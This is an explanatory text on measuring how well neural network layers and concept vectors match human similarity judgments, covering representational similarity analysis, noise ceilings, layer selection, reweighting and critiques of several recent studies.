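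One can apply the same test to a layer by computing the dot product of its activations for each pair of the three images, then choosing the image left out of the pair with the largest dot product. The layer's accuracy is how often this image is the one people chose. Guessing would give an accuracy of 33 percent.

### Comparing a layer with people

The test is RSA with a human table in place of the second layer. Suppose four concepts have these ratings and cosines (all invented):

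| Pair | Human rating | Layer's cosine | Rank by rating | Rank by cosine | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and mug | 5.6 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee and tea | 4.1 | 0.50 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tea and cup | 1.2 | 0.40 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Coffee and cup | 1.0 | 0.60 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Coffee and mug | 0.9 | 0.35 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tea and mug | 0.8 | 0.20 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation for n pairs without ties is

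ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here it is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. Most of the disagreement comes from "coffee" and "cup", which this layer treats as more similar than "coffee" and "tea".

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing tables by rank because there is seldom a reason to expect equal differences in one table to correspond to equal differences in the other. Spearman's correlation has a weakness when one table contains many ties, as tables from a taxonomy do. In their simulation, two crude models that only sorted things into categories had higher Spearman correlations than the true model, but Kendall's τ_A ranked the true model first. Kendall's τ_A is the share of pairs of entries that both tables order the same way, minus the share that they order in opposite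 ways.

As with two layers, we test for significance by shuffling the concept names in one table. Four names can be ordered in 24 ways, and two of these give a correlation of 0.83 or more: the true order, and the one that swaps "coffee" with "tea", which gives 0.89. The p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083. We shuffle the names rather than the six pairs because pairs that share a concept are not independent. Shuffling the pairs would give 0.83 or more in 21 of 720 orders, and the resulting p-value of 0.029 would wrongly suggest significance. Nili and colleagues put the minimum number of concepts at seven, and their software requires 20.

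With enough concepts, a layer that only separated drinks from containers would produce a significant result, even if its order within each category were random. Repeating the test within each category shows whether the layer captures finer distinctions.

### The noise ceiling

People disagree, so even a perfect model would not have a correlation of 1 with each of them. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement that any model could reach given this disagreement. Nili and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds for it. They get the upper bound by correlating each person's table with the average of all tables, which includes that person's own noise. Leaving that person's table out of the average gives the lower bound.

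This requires every person to judge every pair, which is impractical for large collections. Researchers have often used the average correlation between two raters instead, which is 0.61 for WordSim-353 and 0.67 for SimLex-999. That standard is too low, because researchers compare models with the average rating, which is less noisy than any one person's. One early model reached a correlation of 0.71 on WordSim-353, but a single rater's correlation with the average of the other raters was 0.76, so the model was still slightly worse than a typical person.

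Even that is not the ceiling. Suppose each person's ratings are a shared signal plus independent noise, and two people correlate at r. A perfect model would then correlate at √r with one person and at

√( n r / (1 + (n − 1) r) )

with the average of n people. For SimLex-999, that gives 0.82 for one rater and 0.99 for the average of 36. A model that scores 0.67 against the average ratings has therefore matched the agreement between two raters and is still a long way from the ceiling.

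For THINGS, Hebart and colleagues had many people judge the same triplets and computed the share who made the most popular choice, about 68 percent. Their embedding predicted 64 percent of new choices, so it captures most of what people have in common. The 68 percent ceiling is slightly too high because the same answers determine both the most popular choice and its share. This bias would be severe with few people per triplet. If three people chose at random, the most popular choice would have an average share of 63 percent.

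Some collections of human judgments have so little agreement that they can hardly be used to rank models. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked 115 volunteers from social media which of two pairs was more similar. They took the words from SimLex-999 but paired them at random, and replaced some words with photographs. As a result, many questions involved a choice between two pairs whose members had little in common. On questions answered by exactly two people, the two agreed 52.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

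Li and colleagues attribute the low agreement beyond chance partly to the even split between the two answers. That can't be right, because an even split between two options minimizes chance agreement. They also stress that 75.7 percent of the questions with several answers had a majority, but an odd number of answers to a two-option question always has one.

Their data for word-only questions are probably better than the 52.8 percent suggests. Those questions had about nine answers each, so nearly all the questions with just two answers mixed words and photographs. On the 75 questions with at least 11 answers, the reported variance implies that two people agreed about 56 percent of the time. Even a model that always chose the majority's answer would then match at most about two thirds of individual answers.

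### Choosing the layer and the weights

Reporting only the layer that matches people best always biases the correlation upwards. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true correlation of 0.30 with the human table, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best layer would then score about 0.40 on average. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar errors, so the real bias is smaller.

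The remedy is to choose the layer using some of the concepts and report its score on the others. The concepts have to be split rather than the pairs, because otherwise a concept such as "coffee" could appear in both halves. With 100 concepts split evenly, each half has 1,225 pairs, and the 2,500 pairs with one concept in each half go unused. If one reports the best layer without a split, the shuffling test has to repeat the search for the best layer on each shuffle and record that layer's score.

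Reweighting gives a model more freedom still. It means changing how much each axis of a layer counts, so that the similarities fit human judgments better:

s(u, v) = Σ_k w_k u_k v_k,

with weights w_k learned from the human data. Suppose "coffee" is (2, 1) and "cup" is (2, −1), where the first axis represents the kitchen and the second separates drinks from containers. Their cosine is 0.6. Giving the first axis a weight of 1/4 lowers it to 0, which is what SimLex-999 would call for, and a larger weight would bring it closer to what the raters of WordSim-353 said. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* uses a more general version that also mixes the axes, x′ = Wx + b, and fits it to the THINGS choices.

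A high score after reweighting means that a linear map can recover the distinctions people make from the layer, but not that the layer gives them the same importance as people do, which the score without reweighting measures. The risk of overfitting is also large, because reweighting a layer of width 4,096 involves fitting 4,096 weights, or the far more numerous entries of W, while 100 concepts provide only 4,950 pairs. As with the choice of layer, the score has to be computed on concepts that were not used in the fit.

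### Words in context

The SimLex-999 raters saw pairs of words without sentences. Hill and colleagues argue that the other word in the pair usually makes the meaning clear, so that "cup" next to "mug" is something to drink from. Averaging a model's activations for "cup" over many sentences will mix this meaning with others, because some of the sentences will be about football trophies. Giving the model both words in one prompt would fix this, but "cup" would then have a different vector in every pair, and the table would no longer describe one vector per concept. It is fairer to choose sentences that use the intended meaning and check that the result holds for other sentences.

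One can also ask the model for similarity judgments instead of using its activations. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) asked 77 language models which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 of the THINGS objects. The researchers chose this method partly because there is no general way to tell which part of a model contains its knowledge of meaning. People and models do nearly the same task, but the result describes the models' answers rather than any particular layer.

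### Differences between people

A table of similarity judgements averaged across participants may not describe any of them. If half judge objects by their use and half by their looks, the average matches neither group. In THINGS, the same person gave the same answer to a repeated triplet 86 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent agreement between people. Hebart and colleagues consider the 86 percent an upper estimate, since the repeat came after only 16 to 20 other triplets and people may have remembered their answer. Still, much of what looks like noise in the average is probably consistent disagreement between people.

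Durstewitz and Buehler tried to measure such disagreement directly. They asked 125 people, four fifths of them non-native speakers of English, to define nine concepts such as "plant", "jacket" and "chess" in their own words. A language model turned each definition into a vector. The average cosine between two people's definitions ranged from 0.57 for "plant" to 0.69 for "jacket". Some people's definitions were further from everyone else's, and this accounted for between 65 and 73 percent of the variation in the distances between definitions.

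Durstewitz and Buehler interpret that share as individual distinctiveness, but each person defined each concept only once. Their data therefore can't distinguish someone with an unusual idea of a jacket from someone who phrased an ordinary idea oddly. Asking people for a second definition some weeks later would separate the two cases.

In their other, more informative test, participants chose which of two descriptions better fitted their idea of a concept, such as a tall oak or a potted orchid for "plant". They chose the description closer to their own definition 63.0 percent of the time, and the one closer to another participant's definition 60.6 percent of the time. Personal differences therefore exist, but the vectors capture only a little of them, since people repeated their own choices 89.3 percent of the time. The vectors can't replace human ratings as a standard for testing language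 models, because the similarities between them come from a language model.

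## How well each layer's concept similarities match human judgments

Most tests against human judgments use a layer's activations for whole words or images. Fewer use concept vectors such as CAVs or differences of means. A good score for activations doesn't guarantee a good score for concept vectors, because a word's activation also reflects its spelling, its frequency and the sentence around it, whereas a difference of means cancels whatever both sets of examples share.

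### Recovering human ratings from a layer

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) tested how well the activations at each layer of ten language models predict 58 properties of words. Most are human data, such as ratings of how pleasant or concrete a word is, or the time people take to recognise it. Others, such as word frequency, come from text. At each layer, Tikhomirova and Wulff fitted a penalised linear regression from the words' activations to each property, using 4,000 words at a time, and computed R² on held-out words.

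Each word's activation was extracted in three ways: from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word ...?", and as an average over 50 sentences from the web. Context improved the prediction of every property, and the average over sentences gave the best predictions.

The main score is selectivity, the R² for the real values minus the R² for shuffled ones. By this score, the last layer was never the best for any combination of property and model. The best layer was in the last fifth of the network less than 1 percent of the time for the decoders, which predict the next word, and 7 percent of the time for the encoders, which read a whole sentence at once as BERT does.

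The figure for encoders depends heavily on the score used, and rises to 30 percent with plain R². Shuffled ratings gave an R² between −0.58 and −0.01, because an overfitted regression predicts worse than always guessing the mean. If two layers both have an R² of 0.5 for the real ratings, but −0.4 and −0.1 for the shuffled ones, their selectivities are 0.9 and 0.6, even though both layers predict the real ratings equally well. Plain R² is therefore the safer guide to the best layer. The conclusion for decoders holds with either score, since plain R² puts only 0.5 percent of their best layers in the last fifth.

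The exact position of the peak means little, because the scores for words in context stayed at 80 to 90 percent of their maximum through much of the network. The order in which properties peak is more dependable. Frequency peaked early, while pleasantness and concreteness peaked later. When Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked the properties by the depth at which they peaked, any two models' rankings correlated above 0.30, and some pairs of the same type exceeded 0.70.

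A layer can contain human ratings in this sense without arranging words as people do. Suppose one axis of a layer separates ceremonies from weather and a weaker one separates pleasant from unpleasant:

| Word | Activation |
|---|---|
| Wedding | (3, 1) |
| Funeral | (3, −1) |
| Sunshine | (−3, 1) |
| Storm | (−3, −1) |

A regression can recover pleasantness perfectly from the layer's second axis. But the cosine similarity is 0.8 between "wedding" and "funeral" and −0.8 between "wedding" and "sunshine". If people judged these words only by pleasantness, their similarity table would have a correlation of −0.41 with the layer's.

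### Language models and judgments of similarity

In 2020, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie averaged each word's activations in BERT, GPT-2 and similar models over many sentences, then compared the cosines between words with human similarity ratings, including WordSim-353 and SimLex-999. Agreement was generally better in earlier layers than in the last ones. The same year, Vulić and colleagues tested BERT models in six languages and also found more knowledge of word meanings in the lower layers, though it was spread across several layers. These models are much smaller than current ones, so the best depth may be different in newer models.

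A more recent test has a noise ceiling but uses descriptions of pictures instead of single words. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used data from people who had arranged 100 photographs by similarity. They passed six kinds of captions for the photographs, one written by people and five by AI models, through five language models trained only on text. They then correlated the similarity table from each layer with each person's arrangement.

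The best combination, captions from the model Pixtral and activations from Qwen3 Embedding, came close to the lower bound of the noise ceiling. Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, both trained to represent the meaning of whole texts, matched human judgments better than BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 did. Bavaresco and colleagues used the best layer for each participant, which makes these scores somewhat too high and favours models with more layers.

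Agreement peaked in the middle-to-late layers of both embedding models, but the best layer depended on the human data. The people who made the similarity judgments had also looked at photographs in a brain scanner. In Qwen3, layer 24 best matched the similarities between responses in brain areas for faces and bodies, while layer 31 was the best match for areas that respond to places. In KaLM, the best matches were layers 24 to 34 for the face and body areas and layer 46 for the place areas.

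### A model's layers and its own choices

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared the layers of eight language models with the models' own answers. The study shows how far answers can stand in for layers, which matters because many comparisons with people use only a model's answers. It has no human data, so it can't show whether a layer matches human judgments.

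The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the vocabulary was 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, Schiekiera and colleagues gave a model a word and 16 candidates, and it had to pick the two "most similar or closely related" to that word. Over 313 trials per word, each of the other nouns appeared once as a candidate. In the free-association task, the model named five associated words, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per word.

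They built a table from these answers, with one row per word recording how often the model chose or named each other word in response. They gave less weight to answers that were common for every word, then computed the cosine between rows. Two words therefore count as similar if they lead to the same answers, even if the model never picks one for the other. The instructions mix similarity with relatedness, since their example gives "cat" and "leash" as answers for "dog", so a layer could match these choices well and still do badly on SimLex-999.

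For the layers, they centred the activations, took cosines and correlated the result with the table of answers. They also compared each model with a consensus, the average table over all layers of the other seven models. The correlations are averages over all layers and models:

| Text from which they took the word's activation | Forced choice | Free association | Consensus of other models | Depth of best match with forced choice |
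|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 50 sentences | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.57 | About 72% |
| Question about the word's meaning | 0.43 | 0.18 | About 0.8 | About 30% |
| Forced-choice instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | About 0.8 | About 30% |
| Free-association instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | About 0.8 | About 30% |

A model's best depth moves from about a third of the way through the network to almost three quarters when only the text around the word changes. Schiekiera and colleagues think that averaging over ordinary sentences mixes different senses and topics, which dilutes the word's meaning. In the three prompts, the text before the word also indicates that a single word is the subject, which may bring out its meaning in an earlier layer.

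Averaging over sentences gave the worst match here but the best predictions in Tikhomirova and Wulff's study, although both studies used the same question and the same kind of sentences. The different measures may explain this. A regression can ignore variation unrelated to the property it predicts, whereas a cosine includes every dimension. The averaged vectors could therefore contain more information about a word even though their cosine similarities match human judgments less well.

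The average correlation with forced choice also varied widely between models, from 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B with the forced-choice instructions to 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with averaged sentences. Even where the overall correlation is moderate, the nearest neighbours can differ. On average, only one of the five nouns nearest to a given noun in a layer was also among its five nearest by forced choice. The overlap between a layer and the other models' consensus was about half.

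Studies of models' answers don't necessarily show how well their layers match human judgments. Studdiford and colleagues, for example, found that models trained to follow instructions matched human similarity choices better than models without this training, while the number of parameters had little influence. The training may have changed how the layers arrange objects, or only how the models use that arrangement to answer, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

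### Image networks

The standard human data for image networks are the odd-one-out choices from THINGS. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested more than 75 networks on these choices in work first released in 2022. Studdiford and colleagues note that the training data and training objective strongly predicted the networks' agreement with people, while architecture and size had little effect.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also reweighted the networks' axes with a linear map fitted to the human choices. This raised the agreement substantially, including on two sets of human judgments they hadn't used for the fit. Agreement was still poor for some concepts, such as objects connected with royalty or sport.

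*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) trains networks to imitate a model fitted to human choices. These networks agree with people better on several similarity tasks. The improvement comes from training on human choices, so it isn't evidence that a network would arrange concepts the same way without that training.

Most of this research uses one late layer of each network, so it provides little evidence about how the match with human judgments changes across layers. Bavaresco and colleagues cite earlier studies in which late layers of convolutional networks agreed with people's similarity judgments, but Studdiford and colleagues cite others in which intermediate layers were closer to human perception than the final ones. These findings are compatible if the studies asked people to judge different kinds of similarity. People judging whether two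 pictures look alike may rely on texture and colour, which a network may discard before its last layer. What the objects are matters more when people judge whether they belong together.

Bavaresco and colleagues' study of 100 photographs suggests that what objects are matters a great deal to how people judge similarity. The study also tested two image networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each in three versions with different training. The best captions matched people's arrangement of the photographs better than any image network did, even though the models that processed the captions never received the pixels. People apparently arranged the photographs largely by properties they could put into words.

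Another approach is to compare the dimensions that explain the choices. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reports that Du and colleagues collected odd-one-out choices about the 1,854 THINGS objects from ChatGPT-3.5 and from Gemini Pro Vision, which also processes images. They fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices, as Hebart and colleagues had done with people's. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related", and the models' dimensions were strongly aligned with the human ones. The number of dimensions depends on how the fitting procedure penalises and removes them, so the equal number is not evidence of similarity. The result also concerns the models' answers, so it doesn't show which layers, if any, arrange concepts this way.

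Mahner and colleagues (2025) used activations from a late layer of VGG16 to simulate odd-one-out choices, then fitted dimensions to those choices. The network's dimensions were much more often visual than the human ones, which more often concerned meaning. A moderate correlation between the network's similarity table and the human one could hide this difference, because objects with similar meanings often look similar too. For example, a network that grouped animals by fur and legs would match the judgments of people who grouped them as living things.

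### Concept vectors and taxonomies

Fong and Vedaldi compared their Net2Vec vectors with WordNet. In *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues compared WordNet with the classes of VGG16 and several ResNets trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes.

One method represents a concept by a vector assigned to a neuron, rather than by a direction in a layer. It correlates the activations of every pair of neurons over a set of test images, then builds a graph connecting the pairs whose correlation is above 0.3. A standard algorithm uses this graph to assign each neuron a vector, so that neurons with similar connections get similar vectors. The vector of the output neuron for "dog" represents the concept "dog".

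The cosines between these vectors correlated positively with the closeness of the classes in WordNet. The correlation was highest for a ResNet-152 with extra outputs trained to predict broader categories, which isn't surprising because its training labels included part of the hierarchy. The algorithm that gave the better match varied by data set, so part of any difference between networks may come from the algorithm. Each vector draws on the whole network, so the result doesn't show at which layer the similarities begin to follow WordNet.

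Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) studied concept-based models, which predict named concepts as an intermediate step towards their answer. They found that the concept representations of current methods were unstable and failed to capture known relations between concepts, even though these models have labels for every concept, which should make them an easy case. A model can predict "wing" and "feather" accurately without placing their representations close together, because its training doesn't require it.

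### The geometry of trust

In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) compared concept vectors with psychological theories instead of ratings. They used GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer language model from 2021. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 100 one-line stories that showed the concept and 100 that showed its opposite, all about two colleagues named Katherine and Alice. The researchers computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer and averaged these vectors over all layers. Kocielnik and colleagues' data showed that this averaging can distort the comparison.

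They then took the cosine between "Katherine trusts Alice" and the concepts that each of five theories connects with trust. Castelfranchi's theory had the highest average. It treats trust as a set of beliefs about another person's competence, willingness and predictability. Mayer's, which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, had the lowest, mainly because of two concepts. The cosine between trust and risk was −0.85, and between trust and benevolence −0.14. The third column below leaves these two out:

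| Theory | Average cosine with trust | Average without risk and benevolence | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | 0.73 | 0.73 | 8 of 10 |
| Marsh | 0.70 | 0.70 | 7 of 9 |
| McAllister | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4 of 5 |
| McKnight | 0.66 | 0.83 | 5 of 6 |
| Mayer | 0.45 | 0.72 | 5 of 9 |

Without the two concepts, McKnight's theory would rank first and Mayer's would almost equal Castelfranchi's. The ranking therefore depends on whether these two cosines are right. Debnath and colleagues also ranked the theories by the number of concepts with a cosine above 0.6, but this favours theories that list many concepts. McKnight's theory also ranks first by the share of concepts above 0.6.

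The threshold of 0.6 is low. It is the cosine that 20 percent of pairs exceeded in a list of general concepts, half positive, such as "happiness", and half negative, such as "anger". Only about half of the pairs combine two concepts of the same tone, so if all the high cosines are among those, about 41 percent of same-tone pairs exceed the threshold. A positive concept could therefore pass it without being specifically related to trust.

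Benevolence is the more puzzling of the two mismatches. Its stories, in which Alice either helps Katherine kindly or harms her on purpose, resemble those for "cooperation". Cooperation has a cosine of 0.90 with trust, so if benevolence has a cosine of −0.14 with trust, its cosine with cooperation can be at most 0.31. It would be strange for a language model to represent kind help and cooperation so differently, so an error in the stories, the labels or the averaging seems at least as likely.

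Mayer's theory may also not be a suitable standard for risk. In the theory, trust makes people willing to take risks, so trust and risk are related, like coffee and cups, but not similar. A vector for risk could contain the danger in the stories as well as Katherine's willingness to face it. It would be fairer to have people rate how similar the concepts are in these stories and compare their ratings with the cosines at each layer.

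### Two readings of a mismatch

When a layer's concept similarities differ from human judgments, either the measure is wrong or the network organises the concepts differently from people. Debnath and colleagues favour the second explanation for risk and benevolence, and conclude that the model doesn't encode the associations that the theories assume. But using a different measure can greatly change the result for the same network.

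Schiekiera and colleagues used the same models, words and layers, and found an average correlation with the layers of 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. Free association gives a sparse table because each word leads to a few answers that other words seldom share, and rare answers add noise. Compressing that table to fewer dimensions improved its agreement with the layers, but compressing the forced-choice table made little difference. The measurement therefore caused at least part of the low agreement for free association.

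*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference in the models' answers. The models' ratings of sentences agreed fairly well with people's when compared directly. When the comparison used similarity tables, the agreement was substantially lower, and also lower than the agreement between people. Someone who looked only at the direct ratings would conclude that the models interpret sarcasm and slang much as people do, but the tables make that conclusion less certain. The two results are compatible, because a model can give each sentence roughly the right rating and still get the finer relations between sentences wrong.

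Other mismatches are harder to explain as measurement errors. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared ratings by people and by language models on ten dimensions of meaning. In the models' similarity table, animacy (whether something is alive) was dissimilar to the other dimensions, while in the human table space was the most dissimilar. People and models rated words on the same dimensions, so the difference between a cosine and a human rating scale can't explain this. But the result again comes from the models' answers, and one would have to check whether it holds for other words and instructions before attributing it to how the models organise concepts.

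Several checks can help to separate the two readings:

| Check | If the measure is wrong | If the network organises concepts differently |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the similarities again with other examples or contexts | The mismatch changes or disappears | The mismatch remains |
| Use another recipe for the vectors, or centre and whiten them | The mismatch changes or disappears | The mismatch remains |
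| Ask the model to choose between the same concepts | It chooses as people do | Its choices show the same mismatch |
| Change the activations along the disputed relation | Its choices hardly change | Its choices change as the relation predicts |

No single check is decisive. A model's choices might match people's even when the measure correctly finds a mismatch at an earlier layer, because later layers may rearrange the concepts. Repeating the measurement at each layer would show whether that happens. A mismatch that persists when the examples change might still come from a bias that all the examples share, such as Katherine and Alice always being office colleagues.

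Researchers often try reweighting first, but the results are harder to interpret. If a map fitted to some concepts also improves the match with human judgments on other concepts, the layer already contained the information but weighted it differently than people do. The mismatch could be a fault of the measure, because cosine similarity depends on the units of the axes, or a real difference in organisation, if the network itself gives more weight to texture than to function when it classifies images. Deciding between these requires measuring how much each axis influences the output. If reweighting fails on concepts outside the fit, even with plenty of data, the layer probably lacks the distinction or encodes it in a way that no linear map can recover.

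For the trust vectors, one could first compute the cosine between benevolence and cooperation at every layer, using new stories. If it were high at most layers and low only after averaging, the averaging would be the cause of the low similarity. If it were low at every layer, one could prompt GPT-J to identify which stories about kindness and cooperation describe similar behaviour. The second reading would become plausible only if GPT-J's answers also separated the two concepts.

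### Agreement without use

A layer can arrange concepts as people do even if the network doesn't use that arrangement. In the earlier example with cats, dogs, cars and trucks, layer A has a strong axis that separates animals from vehicles and a weak axis that separates small things from large ones. If people judge two concepts as similar when both are animals or both are vehicles, the correlation between their similarity table and the layer's is 0.97. Now suppose the later layers use only the weak axis. Setting the strong axis to zero would leave every output the same, but the correlation with people's judgments would fall to −0.5.

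The human-like arrangement may be a by-product of the training data, in which cats and dogs appear in similar settings. A network that records these settings will place "cat" near "dog" whether or not its task requires the relation. Ramidi and Scharp make a broader version of this point about networks with similar representations. The shared structure could come from the methods that produce the vectors, or from the human and earthly conditions under which all the data arose, so the similarity doesn't show that the networks have found a structure independent of people.

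Tikhomirova and Wulff caution that, in their own results, a property recoverable from a layer does not necessarily influence what the model writes. Schiekiera and colleagues likewise call their findings correlational, and propose removing or changing particular activations to test whether the model's choices shift as predicted.

Testing whether a model uses the similarity between two concepts requires a task that depends on it. For example, one could tell a model that robins carry an invented disease and ask how likely sparrows and trucks are to carry it. People extend such facts to similar things, so a model that uses the similarity between robins and sparrows should rate sparrows as more likely. One could then remove what the activations for the two birds have in common at a given layer and repeat the question. If the gap between the ratings for sparrows and trucks shrinks much more than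 it does after removing random directions that disrupt the model's output on unrelated text equally, the model was using that common part. If the gap stays the same, either the layer's agreement with human judgments did not contribute to the answer or the model had another way to reach it.
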